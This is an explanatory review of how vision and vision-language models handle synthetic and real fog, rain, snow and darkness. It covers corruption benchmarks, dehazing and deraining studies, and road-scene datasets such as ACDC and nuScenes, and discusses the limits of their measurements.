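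Saxena and colleagues do not list separate losses for fog, rain and snow at high severity, but their rankings limit how large these can be. Only enlargement, elastic distortion and zoom blur at high severity lowered scores more than turning the picture upside down did. High-severity fog, frost, snow, rain and spatter therefore each lowered scores by at most 10.3 points on average. None of them was among the five most harmful high-severity corruptions for any model, which sets a tighter limit for some models. Each kind of weather lowered scores by at most 5.7 points for the largest Qwen model and 7.8 for the smaller Molmo2 model. On MMMU-Pro, the lightest snow lowered two of the models' scores by 1.5 and 1.2 points.

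The settings list fog opacities of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and rain and snow densities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, but it is hard to tell how thick the fog was. An opacity of 1.0 cannot mean a blank picture, since removing the picture entirely lowered the score by 46.7 points.

The number of errors also varied by model. Across all five kinds of weather, the largest Qwen model made 64% as many errors as Gemma, and the smallest InternVL model made 99% as many. The InternVL model with 14 billion parameters made 91% as many errors as Gemma, while the one with 8 billion made 78% as many. The larger of these two was also less accurate on clear pictures.

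### Whether harm rises with severity

People who design these benchmarks usually assume that a stronger setting makes a picture harder. Saxena and colleagues tested this by comparing each model's loss at low, mid and high severity for each of the 42 graded corruptions. They counted a violation whenever the loss was higher at one severity than at the next level up. They also calculated the rank correlation between severity and loss, which is 1 when the loss always rises with severity and 0 when it tends neither to rise nor to fall.

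On MMBench, 30.2% of cases were violations and the average correlation was 0.71. On MMMU-Pro, where the picture matters less, the figures were 56.1% and 0.34. Saxena and colleagues conclude that severity does not reliably predict what is hard for a model.

The MMBench losses follow severity more closely than that conclusion suggests. If the three losses came in random order, five in six cases (83%) would be violations. Many of the violations may also be due to which questions were sampled. At low severity, 80% of the losses were one point or less, and one point on MMBench is fewer than nine questions. A difference of two or three questions between levels is enough to count as a violation. Saxena and colleagues argue that the violations are real because the program produces the same damage every time, but this removes only the randomness in the damage. A different set of 869 questions could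 still reverse many of the small differences.

Severity is therefore a fairly good guide to harm within most single corruptions, but a poor one across different corruptions. An operator has some reason to expect thick fog to be worse than thin fog for a given model. Judging by eye whether fog is worse than a roughened windscreen is much less reliable, since the mildest glass blur did more harm than the most severe darkening.

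### Why weather looks less costly than in 2019

A second recent study also found that other kinds of damage were worse than weather. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 849 multiple-choice questions, with 19 corruptions at five severities. Each model's average loss of accuracy was between 4.0 and 11.5 percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL lost the most, although it was the most accurate on clear pictures. Blur did the most damage to answers that models had got right on clear pictures.

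These losses are not typical of everyday use, because Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions and chose ones where three small models' answers changed when the pictures were damaged. The selection also reduced the share of questions about driving. But it exposes changes that cancel out in an average. About 23% of the originally right answers became wrong under damage, and about 10% of the originally wrong ones became right. A model with many wrong answers can therefore seem to improve in mild fog while losing some of the answers it had right. Models also often kept the right answer but gave it a lower probability, so recognition can weaken while the score stays the same.

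The contrast with 2019, when fog raised ResNet-50's error from 24% to 54%, has at least three possible causes. ResNet-50 had to choose among 1,000 labels, whereas MMBench offers a few answers and the models got about 41% right without being given the images. The newer models were also trained on far more pictures. The fog differs too, because each benchmark has its own program and scale. No experiment has separated these causes, so the small losses on MMBench do not prove that models have overcome fog. The type of picture can also change the result, as Zhang and colleagues found with bird photographs.

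### What synthetic weather leaves out

Synthetic fog that ignores distance misses the situation that matters most on a road, where a near object is clear and a far one is at the limit of detection. If the meteorological visibility is 100 m, the five severities of fog in ImageNet-C make everything in the picture look as if it were between 31 and 46 m away, so no object is as faint as one at 100 m or as clear as one at 5 m. Ozdag and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring distance, and driving simulators can avoid it because they store the position of every object.

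Synthetic fog also gets noise wrong. In real fog, an object's contrast fades but the random noise in the recording does not. A program that adds fog to a clear photograph fades the noise too, so the faint object stands out from the noise as clearly as before. After that, only rounding and compression destroy information, and fog at severity 5 still leaves about 64 of the 256 brightness steps. This may make synthetic fog easier for a model than real fog. The patchy clouds have the opposite effect because they add shapes that uniform fog does not have. We can't tell which effect is larger without photographs of real fog.

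Synthetic rain is even less realistic. ImageNet-C's main set has no rain, and the settings in VLM-RobustBench control only the density of the rain and how much of the picture the spatter covers. Neither benchmark has a setting for spray from a lorry, reflections on a wet road, or a drop on the lens that bends the light from a pedestrian.

The benchmarks also provide little evidence about human difficulty. Their designers ordered the severities by judgement, and neither Hendrycks and Dietterich nor Saxena and colleagues measured how well people recognise the damaged pictures. A mismatch between severity and model error therefore shows only that model error differs from the designers' judgement of difficulty. It would be evidence about human difficulty only if people answered the same questions about the same pictures, or if the severity scale were based on measured human performance, as in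 work on visually continuous robustness.

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the corruptions in their benchmark, because a network trained on them looks more robust than it is. Nobody can enforce this for models trained on web images, because collections such as LAION already contain pictures degraded by weather. A good score in synthetic fog may therefore reflect training on similar pictures. The score is still useful to an operator whose roads have the same kind of fog, but it is weak evidence of how the model will handle damage that was absent from its training data.

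Synthetic tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in use. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes an argument that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications because it treats every corrupted picture as unexpected, even if the model has just processed many others with the same corruption. A car camera recording 30 frames per second captures more than 100,000 foggy frames in an hour of fog. A system could adjust to the average brightness and contrast of recent frames, but a benchmark that scores each picture separately would not measure any benefit from this.

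## Whether removing fog and rain from images helps models

Software can remove much of the visible fog or rain from a photograph, so researchers can test whether these conditions hurt models for the same reason that they hurt people. If they do, a photograph that looks clear again should help both. In experiments, removing fog often helps a model trained only on clear pictures but usually does little for one trained on foggy pictures. Removing rain has often made detection worse.

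### How dehazing and deraining work

Dehazing runs the fog equation backwards. If a program knows the airlight A and the fraction of light left, t, at each pixel, it can calculate

scene = (pixel − A × (1 − t)) / t

The program has to estimate both values from a single photograph. The dark channel prior, a well-known method from 2009, relies on the fact that most small patches of a clear outdoor photograph contain a pixel whose value is close to zero in at least one colour channel. In fog, almost all of that pixel's brightness in that channel is airlight, so t is about 1 − (lowest value / A). If the airlight is 200 and the lowest value in a patch is 120, t is 0.4. The estimate is wrong for a white van, which has no dark pixels even in clear air.

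Newer fog-removal programs are mostly neural networks that learn from pairs of pictures, one clear and one with synthetic fog. Some use diffusion models, which generate a picture from random noise step by step. *FDIR* (2026), a paper on restoring compressed pictures, notes that such methods can generate content that differs from the real scene.

Deraining programs usually treat a rainy picture as a clear scene with bright streaks added, or with patches hidden or blurred by drops. They find the affected areas and fill them in, though what they fill in behind a large drop is largely a guess.

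Researchers often score a restored picture by its similarity to the clear original. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB), is

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / average squared error per pixel)

A PSNR of 20 dB means a typical error of about 26 brightness steps, and 30 dB means about 8. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, and equals 1 for identical pictures. Some researchers also ask people which of several versions looks best.

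### Early tests with haze

*Does Haze Removal Help CNN-based Image Classification?* (Pei, Huang and colleagues, 2018) tested eight dehazing programs on about 15,000 photographs in 257 classes, with five strengths of synthetic haze that thickened with distance. After training on clear pictures, AlexNet classified 71.7% of the clear photographs correctly but only 21.7% in the thickest haze. The best dehazing program raised this to 42.5%. Training AlexNet on pictures with the same haze, without dehazing, raised it to 51.9%. Dehazing both the training and the test pictures gave about the same accuracy as dehazing neither.

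A longer study by the same researchers, *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification* (Pei, Huang and colleagues, 2018), gives fuller results for VGG-16 and the dark channel prior. The table shows accuracy in per cent. VGG-16 scored 81.0% without haze.

| Haze strength | Trained on clear pictures | Same network, dehazed test pictures | Trained on the same haze |
|---|---|---|---|
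| 1.5 | 74.6 | 75.7 | 78.6 |
| 2 | 68.7 | 74.3 | 77.7 |
| 3 | 54.0 | 67.1 | 75.3 |
| 4 | 41.8 | 55.0 | 72.3 |
| 5 | 33.0 | 43.0 | 67.8 |

The thickest haze lowered the network's accuracy by 48 percentage points, and training on haze recovered 35 of them. The hazy pictures therefore still contained enough detail to recognise most of the objects, and most of the loss came from the network's unfamiliarity with haze. A network trained on all strengths of haze together did slightly better in the thickest haze, at 69.2%, and lost only 1.3 points on clear pictures, though it also had seven times as many training pictures.

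Real haze gave a similar result. On hazy photographs from the web, VGG-16 scored 62.3% after training on clear photographs and 81.2% after training on hazy ones. Training only on hazy photographs lowered its accuracy on clear ones from 98.0% to 88.7%. After training on a mixture of the two, it scored 97.7% on clear photographs and 76.7% on hazy ones.

Pei and colleagues also looked for a link between appearance and accuracy. Across the eight programs, the rank correlation of accuracy with PSNR or SSIM ranged from −0.52 to 0.69, depending on the strength of the haze. This is weak evidence that appearance doesn't matter, because correlations of that size easily arise by chance among eight programs, and because the networks used in the calculation were trained on each program's own output and differed little in accuracy. They separately sorted 2,570 dehazed pictures by eye into better and worse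 results, and VGG was about equally accurate on both groups.

### Early tests with rain

*Single Image Deraining* (Li, Araujo and colleagues, 2019) tested four detectors on pictures of real rain, 2,495 from cars and 2,048 from traffic surveillance cameras. The detectors, all trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs, processed each picture before and after deraining. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. "Best program" is the highest score among five deraining programs, including CGAN.

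| Camera and detector | Rainy picture | Best program | CGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Faster R-CNN | 16.5 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Car, YOLO-V3 | 27.8 | 26.7 | 23.8 |
| Car, SSD-512 | 17.7 | 17.1 | 16.7 |
| Car, RetinaNet | 23.9 | 21.7 | 19.3 |
| Surveillance, Faster R-CNN | 22.7 | 21.4 | 18.0 |
| Surveillance, YOLO-V3 | 23.3 | 21.8 | 18.7 |
| Surveillance, SSD-512 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Surveillance, RetinaNet | 12.8 | 10.9 | 9.4 |

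Deraining lowered the score in 35 of the 40 combinations of program, detector and camera. CGAN gave the worst result in six of the eight pairings of detector and camera, yet the 11 raters liked its output best on pictures with rain streaks and second best on pictures with rain and mist. For both kinds of picture, they preferred every program's output to the untouched original.

However, the raters judged 27 pictures from the web and none of the road pictures. The road pictures also have no clear versions for comparison, so the low scores may be due more to small, distant objects than to rain. If rain lowered the detectors' scores only slightly, removing it could raise them only slightly, and any damage the program did to the pictures would lower them.

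Li and colleagues describe the rain in the car pictures as most like drops on a lens, and the rain in the surveillance pictures as most like rain with mist, but they report using programs trained on the opposite type for each. Either the descriptions are swapped or the programs were poorly matched to the rain.

The raters' preferences and the haze study's sorting by eye both measure how good a picture looks. Neither study tested whether people recognise more objects after restoration. The studies show that better-looking pictures are not always easier for a model. Restoration may also have helped people less than the pictures' appearance suggests.

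### The gap in recent studies

Even with newer programs, pictures that look better are not always easier to recognise. *HazyDet* (2024) tested nine dehazing programs on pictures taken from drones, using a Faster R-CNN trained only on clear pictures. RIDCP, a program designed for real haze, raised mAP the most, from 39.5 to 44.8 in synthetic haze and from 21.5 to 24.2 in real haze, but its output had the third-lowest PSNR of the nine, 16.2 dB. C2PNet had the highest PSNR, 21.3 dB, but raised mAP by only 3.4 points in synthetic haze and 0.9 in real haze.

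Similarity to the original image, measured by SSIM, was of some use in predicting detection. In synthetic haze, the eight programs other than RIDCP rank in almost the same order by SSIM as by detection. The match is poorer in real haze. The dark channel prior, which had the second-highest SSIM, raised mAP by 4.5 points in synthetic haze but lowered it by 0.9 points in real haze.

One reason is that programs trained on synthetic haze often remove real haze badly. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review with its own experiments, trained eight programs on synthetic haze and applied them to real hazy satellite pictures. Their PSNR was between 10.8 and 15.6 dB, which corresponds to typical errors of 42 to 74 brightness steps. *A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth* (2022) tested programs on measured levels of real haze, and a program that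 can learn from unpaired hazy and clear photographs gave the best detection with three detectors.

The mismatch extends beyond weather. *Embodied Multimedia* (2026) describes the Machine Preference Database, which rates pictures by how consistently vision models perform on them. Across its more than 2.25 million annotated samples, the usual measures of how good a picture looks to people correlate poorly with model performance.

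### What training on fog reveals

Pei and colleagues argue that dehazing helps only a little because it adds no new information about the scene. But a dehazing program also applies what it learned in its own training, which a recognition model may not have learned. If this is why dehazing helps, the benefit should shrink once the recognition model has been trained on foggy images.

Removing fog and rain from images usually helps models. *Advanced Multiple Linear Regression Based Dark Channel Prior Applied on Dehazing Image* (2021) tested a Mask R-CNN detector on real haze. Dehazing raised mAP from 61.0 to 63.1 when the detector was trained on clear images, but only from 66.08 to 66.15 when it was trained on synthetic haze.

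Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, found the same with small drones. They trained three sizes of the YOLO11 detector on image sets with different shares of foggy pictures, then used them to track drones in videos. Their tracking score starts at 1 and falls with every missed drone, false alarm and mix-up of identities, so it can be negative. The scores below are for the thickest fog and one of the two trackers tested, averaged over four videos and the three detectors.

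| Detector's training | Foggy video | Dehazed video |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures only | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Foggy pictures only | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The averages combine very different results. On one video, dehazing lowered the small fog-trained detector's score from 0.96 to 0.65, while on another it raised the medium fog-trained detector's score from 0.18 to 0.71. The dehazing program was also trained on fog made in the same way as the test fog, so it would probably do worse on real fog.

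The results may also be disappointing because restoration leaves artefacts, such as halos or false textures, that were absent from the detector's training pictures. Retraining the detector on restored pictures tests this explanation, because the training pictures then include the artefacts. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* did this with six dehazing programs and the drone pictures from *HazyDet*. The table gives mAP under a more lenient rule for placing boxes than the one in *HazyDet*, so the scores are higher. For the last column, the detector was trained on pictures restored by the same program, or on hazy pictures if no dehazing program was used.

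| Dehazing program | Detector trained on clear pictures | Detector trained on matching pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 68.0 |
| PSMB-Net | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| DehazeFormer | 61.6 | 68.6 |
| DCIL | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| ASTA | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| LFD-Net | 51.9 | 63.5 |
| SpA-GAN | 47.3 | 63.1 |

When the detector was trained on each program's output, four of the six programs changed its score by less than one point. Most of the earlier differences between them therefore came from how well their output suited a detector trained only on clear pictures. But LFD-Net and SpA-GAN still lowered the score by 4.5 and 4.9 points. Unfamiliar artefacts can't explain those losses, since the detector had trained on them, so these two programs probably destroyed useful detail about objects even as they visibly thinned the fog.

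Results for outlining regions, such as roads and vegetation, differed from those for detection. The same review tested U-Net, a network that labels every pixel, and scored how much its regions overlapped the true ones. Removing haze with DehazeFormer raised the score from 14.9 to 30.4 out of 100 when U-Net had trained on clear pictures, and from 31.0 to 36.2 when it had trained on the same kind of pictures it was tested on. U-Net may have learned too little about haze on its own, so what DehazeFormer had learned still helped. But with matching training, four of the six haze-removal programs lowered the score, SpA-GAN by 17 points.

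An operator without labelled pictures of real fog may gain as much from a good dehazing program as from training on synthetic fog. *HazyDet* tested detectors in real haze. One called VFNet scored 25.6 after training on synthetic haze, and 35.6 after further training on real haze. Another, Faster R-CNN, scored 24.2 when trained on clear images and used with the best dehazing program, though the two detectors are not directly comparable.

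### Restoration trained for recognition

If restoration programs disappoint because their designers tuned them to the human eye, training them to help a recognition model should work better. In *UniRestore*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared programs tuned to the eye with programs trained to help recognition, using ImageNet photographs with the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C. The recognition models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B (a vision transformer), had been trained only on clear pictures. The PSNR figures come from a separate set of photographs with the same kinds of damage.

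| Restoration | Designed for | PSNR (dB) | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | ViT-B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| DiffBIR | Appearance | 22.8 | 59.3 | 68.1 |
| PromptIR | Appearance | 23.9 | 65.3 | 73.9 |
| URIE | Recognition | 17.7 | 66.7 | 74.0 |
| UniRestore | Both | 24.3 | 71.7 | 77.1 |
| Clear original | – | – | 72.8 | 78.7 |

URIE's pictures were much less like the originals than DiffBIR's, but ResNet-50 recognised 7 percentage points more of them. This supports the idea that a program's aim affects how much it helps a model. But UniRestore did best on both measures, so a picture that looks good to people can also be easier for a model to recognise. UniRestore was trained with feedback from ResNet-50 but not from ViT-B, and it improved recognition by both models, so it had not simply learned to exploit ResNet-50's quirks.

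The aim is only part of the explanation. When Chen and colleagues retrained DiffBIR and PromptIR for both appearance and recognition, ResNet-50's accuracy on the programs' output fell by 1 to 2 points. They suggest that these programs can't serve several aims at once. UniRestore was also trained on the same 15 kinds of damage, and the study did not include a ResNet-50 trained on damaged pictures, so we can't tell from it whether restoring pictures works better than retraining the recognition model.

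The benefit was smaller in fog. On street scenes, a network that labels every pixel scored 75.7 on the clear originals and 65.2 after synthetic fog was added. Restoring the foggy images with the programs designed for appearance raised the score to between 66.1 and 66.8, while UniRestore raised it to 70.8. UniRestore recovered about half of the loss, and the others recovered at most 15%.

*ADAM-Dehaze* (AlHindaassi, Alam and Karray, 2025) reports a larger gain, of up to 13 points of mAP. Its system classifies the fog as light, medium or heavy, then sends the picture to a dehazing network built for that density. It optimises restoration and detection together. *Noise-Free One-Step LoRA for Task-Driven Image Restoration with Diffusion Priors* (2026) reports that the developers of EDTR, a diffusion-based restoration system, found that too much generated detail can harm recognition. EDTR therefore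 starts from an only slightly noisy version of the picture and uses few steps, which limits how much detail the model can invent.

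## Tests on real and simulated road scenes in bad weather

On real roads, darkness usually lowers a model's score more than rain, fog or snow does, and rain often lowers it least. Fog's effect tends to fall between those of darkness and rain, but fog can be the worst condition for detecting a distant pedestrian. Researchers get these rankings by sorting labelled road scenes by weather and time of day, then scoring each condition separately. Comparing the scores requires care, because the rainy pictures in such a dataset usually show different streets and traffic from the dry ones.

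### Fog, night, rain and snow in ACDC

For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove around Switzerland and collected 4,006 pictures with an ordinary camera as the only sensor, about 1,000 each in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. The task is to assign every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, person or traffic sign. The score for a class is the area where the network's region and the true region overlap, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The table gives the average over all classes, out of 100. Some networks were trained only on Cityscapes, which shows clear daytime streets, and others on 1,600 ACDC pictures.

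| Network and training pictures | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2, Cityscapes | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 |
| DeepLabv3+, Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| HRNet, Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| DeepLabv2, ACDC | 54.5 | 45.3 | 59.3 | 57.1 |
| HRNet, ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |

Of the four conditions, rain was the mildest and night the worst in every row. Most networks trained on Cityscapes did better in fog than in snow, but those trained on ACDC did slightly better in snow.

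Even in Swiss rain, the mildest condition, HRNet scored only 44.8, compared with 80.4 on Cityscapes. Some of that loss must come from the new country and camera, but Sakaridis and colleagues give no scores for clear pictures of the same places, so the rain's contribution is unknown. After training on ACDC, HRNet scored 77.7 in rain, so most of the loss came from unfamiliar pictures rather than missing information. In rain, the camera also sat behind the windscreen, presumably where the wipers kept the glass clear.

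The ranking of conditions by difficulty changes with the object, so an operator worried about pedestrians would rank them differently from one who looked at the average. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate DeepLabv3+ for each condition, the score for segmenting people was 53.5 in fog, 67.4 at night, 70.8 in rain and 78.2 in snow. Scores for riders and bicycles were also lowest in fog, probably because distant ones have little contrast and cover few pixels. Scores for the road surface were highest at night.

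### What people could not make out

None of the road datasets or simulation studies described below tested how well drivers find the same objects in the same weather. The labelling of ACDC offers an indirect comparison. Annotators first labelled each bad-weather picture on its own and left blank whatever they could not identify with certainty. They then used a clear picture of the same place and the video around the original frame to fill gaps and correct mistakes. People could not reliably identify the regions whose labels changed at this second stage from the bad-weather picture alone.

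Sakaridis and colleagues also calculated what the networks would score if they had correctly marked exactly those regions as uncertain. The table gives the results for the four separately trained copies of DeepLabv3+.

| Score | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| With the unreadable regions excused | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| Difference | 4.4 | 7.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

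The differences show how much the network lost in places where people also struggled. They were largest at night, then in fog, and small in rain and snow. The figures for two other networks were nearly the same. The networks therefore scored worst in the conditions where people found the most areas unreadable, which supports the assumption of shared difficulty, but only for the ranking of conditions.

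Human difficulty only partly explains the size of the losses. DeepLabv3+ scored 14.3 points lower at night than in rain, and excusing errors in regions that people could not read narrows the gap to 7.9 points. More than half of the extra difficulty of night therefore lay in parts of the picture that people could read. Those people were studying image files on a screen, and labelling and checking each picture took 3.3 hours on average. A driver has far less time, but their eyes adapt to the dark.

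### Rain and night in nuScenes

The nuScenes dataset comes from cars with six cameras, five radars and a lidar, driven in the United States and Singapore. The task is to place three-dimensional boxes around ten kinds of object. In the original tests, which *nuScenes* (2019) reports, two camera-only detectors scored 10% lower and 3% higher in rain than on the whole validation set. At night they scored 55% and 58% lower. *RaCFormer* (2024) gives mAP for newer detectors:

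| Detector | Sensors | Sunny | Rain | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayFormer | Cameras | 44.7 | 49.1 | 45.7 | 27.3 |
| RaCFormer | Cameras and radar | 53.2 | 55.7 | 54.1 | 31.6 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 62.9 | 59.2 | 62.8 | 35.4 |

RayFormer, which uses only cameras, did better in rain than in sunshine. This doesn't show that rain helps cameras, because the cars in the rainy scenes are closer and so easier to detect, as *TransCAR* (2023) points out. The "rain" label in *nuScenes* also covers any scene with drops on the windscreen, even if the rain has stopped. On another dataset, recorded from trucks, *EviScope* (2026) reports that its detector's mAP was 21 to 35% lower in rain at every distance. But the trucks drove different routes in the rain, so the weather may not explain the whole drop.

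At night, the lidar-based CenterPoint lost 44% of its score, slightly more than the 40% lost by the camera-based RayFormer. Lidar supplies its own light and should work about as well in the dark, so something other than darkness must have lowered CenterPoint's score. The night scores are therefore not strong evidence that darkness defeats cameras. According to *nuScenes*, the night scenes contain very few objects and are harder for people to label. The validation set has only 15 night scenes, with 602 frames, according to *TransCAR*. An average over ten classes is unreliable in so small a sample, because a class with a handful of examples counts as much as cars do.

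*Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (2021) suggests that darkness itself still makes detection harder for cameras. Its camera detector, YOLOv3, scored 66.8 by day and 41.7 at night on nuScenes, and its score fell by similar proportions on two other datasets. Its lidar detector scored about 3 points higher at night. The lidar score seems to average only two kinds of object, which would explain why it did not drop sharply as CenterPoint's did. If the lidar result shows that the night scenes were no harder apart from the darkness, then darkness caused most of YOLOv3's drop.

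Taken at face value, the three studies also suggest progress. In 2019, the camera detectors lost a much larger share of their score at night than a lidar detector, which lost 36%. By 2024, camera and lidar detectors lost about the same share. With only 602 frames, though, this could be due to chance.

### Fog at different distances

Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues drove 10,000 km in Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland to record rare weather for *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019). Their car carried a pair of ordinary cameras, a thermal camera, radar, two lidars and a gated camera, which flashes infrared light and opens its shutter slightly later, so that it misses most of the light that nearby fog reflects straight back. The labelled pictures include about 5,500 in clear weather, 4,000 in snow or rain, and 1,000 each in light and dense fog. Annotators classed fog as light if they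 judged visibility to be below 1 km, and as dense if they judged it to be below 100 m.

*HRFuser* (2022) tested detectors on these pictures after training them only in clear weather. The detectors had to draw 2D boxes around cars. The "easy" score covers large cars in plain view, and the "hard" score also includes smaller and partly hidden ones. The table gives average precision, the single-class version of mAP.

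| Detector and cars | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only, easy | 79.8 | 80.8 | 71.8 | 78.7 |
| Camera only, hard | 53.7 | 62.1 | 54.1 | 52.7 |
| Four sensors, 2019, hard | 79.5 | 84.9 | 76.7 | 77.9 |
| Four sensors, 2022, hard | 79.5 | 86.5 | 78.2 | 78.1 |

Light fog was the easiest condition in every row, ahead of clear weather. Dense fog lowered the camera-only detector's score on easy cars by 8 points but did not lower its hard score. Fog itself should make detection harder, so the scenes presumably differed in other ways. *SAMFusion* (2025), a later study of the same recordings, says that scenes in bad weather are simpler because fewer people are on the road.

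The results are easier to understand when split by distance. The next table uses figures from *SAMFusion* for locating pedestrians in three dimensions. MVXNet combines a camera with lidar, and SAMFusion adds radar and the gated camera. The day and night columns cover all kinds of weather.

| Detector and distance | Day | Night | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, 0–30 m | 74.5 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 73.9 |
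| MVXNet, 50–80 m | 29.8 | 23.2 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| SAMFusion, 0–30 m | 80.1 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| SAMFusion, 50–80 m | 40.2 | 27.1 | 41.5 | 34.3 |

Fog hardly affected detection within 30 m. Beyond 50 m, MVXNet scored 44% lower in fog than by day, as expected, since contrast falls exponentially with distance. At that range, fog was the worst condition for MVXNet but night was the worst for SAMFusion, so the ranking of conditions by difficulty depended on the sensors. A single score for "fog" averages nearby pedestrians, whom the system detects as usual, with distant ones, whom it often misses.

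Simulation can keep the place and traffic the same while the weather changes. *FogDrive* (2026) uses the driving simulator CARLA to render about 660 scenes in clear air and in three densities of fog, with the same objects in each version. At drawing two-dimensional boxes around objects in camera images, a detector trained on the foggy versions matched one trained and tested on the clear versions. This agrees with the earlier training experiments on haze, though all the fog in *FogDrive* was simulated.

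### How labels and missing pictures distort the comparison

Annotators can label only the objects they see, which can make human and machine difficulty look more alike than they are. Suppose a set of clear pictures contains 100 pedestrians. Annotators label all of them, and a detector finds 90 with no false alarms. In fog, the annotators miss 20 of the 100, but the detector is unaffected and still finds 90, of which 72 are labeled and 18 are not. The test counts those 18 as false alarms, a fifth of all detections, so the detector's score falls only because the annotators missed pedestrians.

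A detector that missed all 20 unlabelled pedestrians would score better than this one, because it would have no false alarms. The test gives no credit for detecting what people cannot see, so it hides the pictures that are hard only for people. It also has no penalty for missing what people missed, which makes fog seem less harmful to a poor detector than it is.

Labels for scenes with poor visibility are more reliable when annotators have information that the model lacks, as in ACDC. Its annotators had clear pictures of the same place, which show a kerb or a signpost but not a pedestrian who has since walked away, so for moving objects they had only the video. *nuScenes* calls it essential to label with both camera and lidar data. This helps at night but less in fog, which weakens lidar too. For *Night-time Scene Parsing with a Large Real Dataset* (2020), two people labelled each picture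 and a third reconciled their versions, but both labellers could still miss the same dark figure.

BDD100K is a large American collection of dashcam pictures. Its labelled pictures come from a single camera. Sakaridis and colleagues went through the 10,000 with pixel labels and found 345 taken at night, 213 in rain, 765 in snow and only 23 in fog. A score from 23 pictures would be almost useless for judging performance in fog. The annotators had also labelled the dark pictures the same way as the clear ones, which caused errors so serious that Sakaridis and colleagues called the labels unreliable. The part of BDD100K meant for object detection has far more night scenes, about 40% of its total.

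Datasets contain few foggy scenes because fog is rare on roads. Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that thick fog accounts for 0.01% of typical driving in North America. They therefore used their foggy pictures only for testing.

Choices about what to score can remove difficult cases as well:

- The makers of the night-time dataset kept only frames without obvious motion blur, although blur is common when a camera needs long exposures in the dark.
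- In the northern European recordings, cars that returned fewer than five lidar points do not count. Fog reduces the number of returns, so it probably removes some of the cars that are hardest to see. Pedestrian labels aimed to be complete, and for SAMFusion fog lowered the long-range score for pedestrians but not for cars.
- *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of highway roadworks, leaves buses, motorcycles and pedestrians out of its night scores because it has too few labelled examples. The remaining classes are easier, which inflates the night total relative to the day.

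Among these distortions, fewer road users and missing difficult cars make bad weather look less harmful to recognition, while unlabelled objects and classes with few examples can make it look more harmful. Rain reduces performance less than night does in both ACDC and nuScenes, even though the two datasets have different tasks and flaws. Fog's ranking relative to rain and night is less certain.

### The weather strength at which detectors fail

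In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) measured how much fog a detector tolerates, which datasets with one score per condition can't show. They added synthetic weather to 100 clear pictures, 60 of them from dashcams, and increased its strength in steps of 2.5%. For each picture, they recorded the strength at which the detector first named a different class than it had on the clear version or moved the box too far. The table gives the average strength at first failure, in per cent, so higher is better.

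| Effect | Detectron2 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 54.2 | 70.0 | 61.1 | 59.0 |
| Rain | 40.4 | 62.1 | 40.2 | 39.4 |
| Snow | 12.5 | 36.5 | 15.1 | 19.3 |
| Shadow | 10.4 | 51.2 | 19.5 | 20.2 |
| Sun flare | 54.5 | 84.4 | 52.7 | 50.4 |
| Brightening | 16.5 | 100 | 25.0 | 24.0 |
| Darkening | 88.5 | 98.8 | 90.5 | 88.6 |

Faster R-CNN, the oldest of the four detectors, tolerated more of every effect than the others, and YOLOv11s barely improved on the older YOLOv5s. Brightening never made Faster R-CNN fail, but it made the other three fail at a quarter of full strength or less.

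The rows of the table are harder to compare, because 40% rain and 40% fog are only settings in a program. The detectors' confidence also dropped sharply as soon as any snow appeared, then rose again as the snow grew heavier. Pettersen and Zhu attribute this to the program, because it happened to all four detectors at once.

Darkening is the clearest example of how simulated conditions can mislead. Night was the worst condition for every network in ACDC, but simulated darkening was nearly the mildest effect for every detector in Pettersen and Zhu's tests. They conclude that the models can work effectively at night. However, a program that dims a daytime photograph leaves the shapes and shading in place and adds none of the headlamp glare, deep shadow or camera noise of a real night, so this result is weak evidence of how the models would perform when driving in the dark.

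Pettersen and Zhu also suggest that relying on Faster R-CNN becomes dangerous above 70% fog, the average level at which it first failed. That limit is too generous because it is an average. The failure points had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, so if they roughly follow a bell curve, half of the pictures failed before 70% and about one in six before 52%. The measure also counts only the best-recognised object in each picture, so a detector could lose a faint cyclist long before it loses the lorry in front and is recorded as failing.

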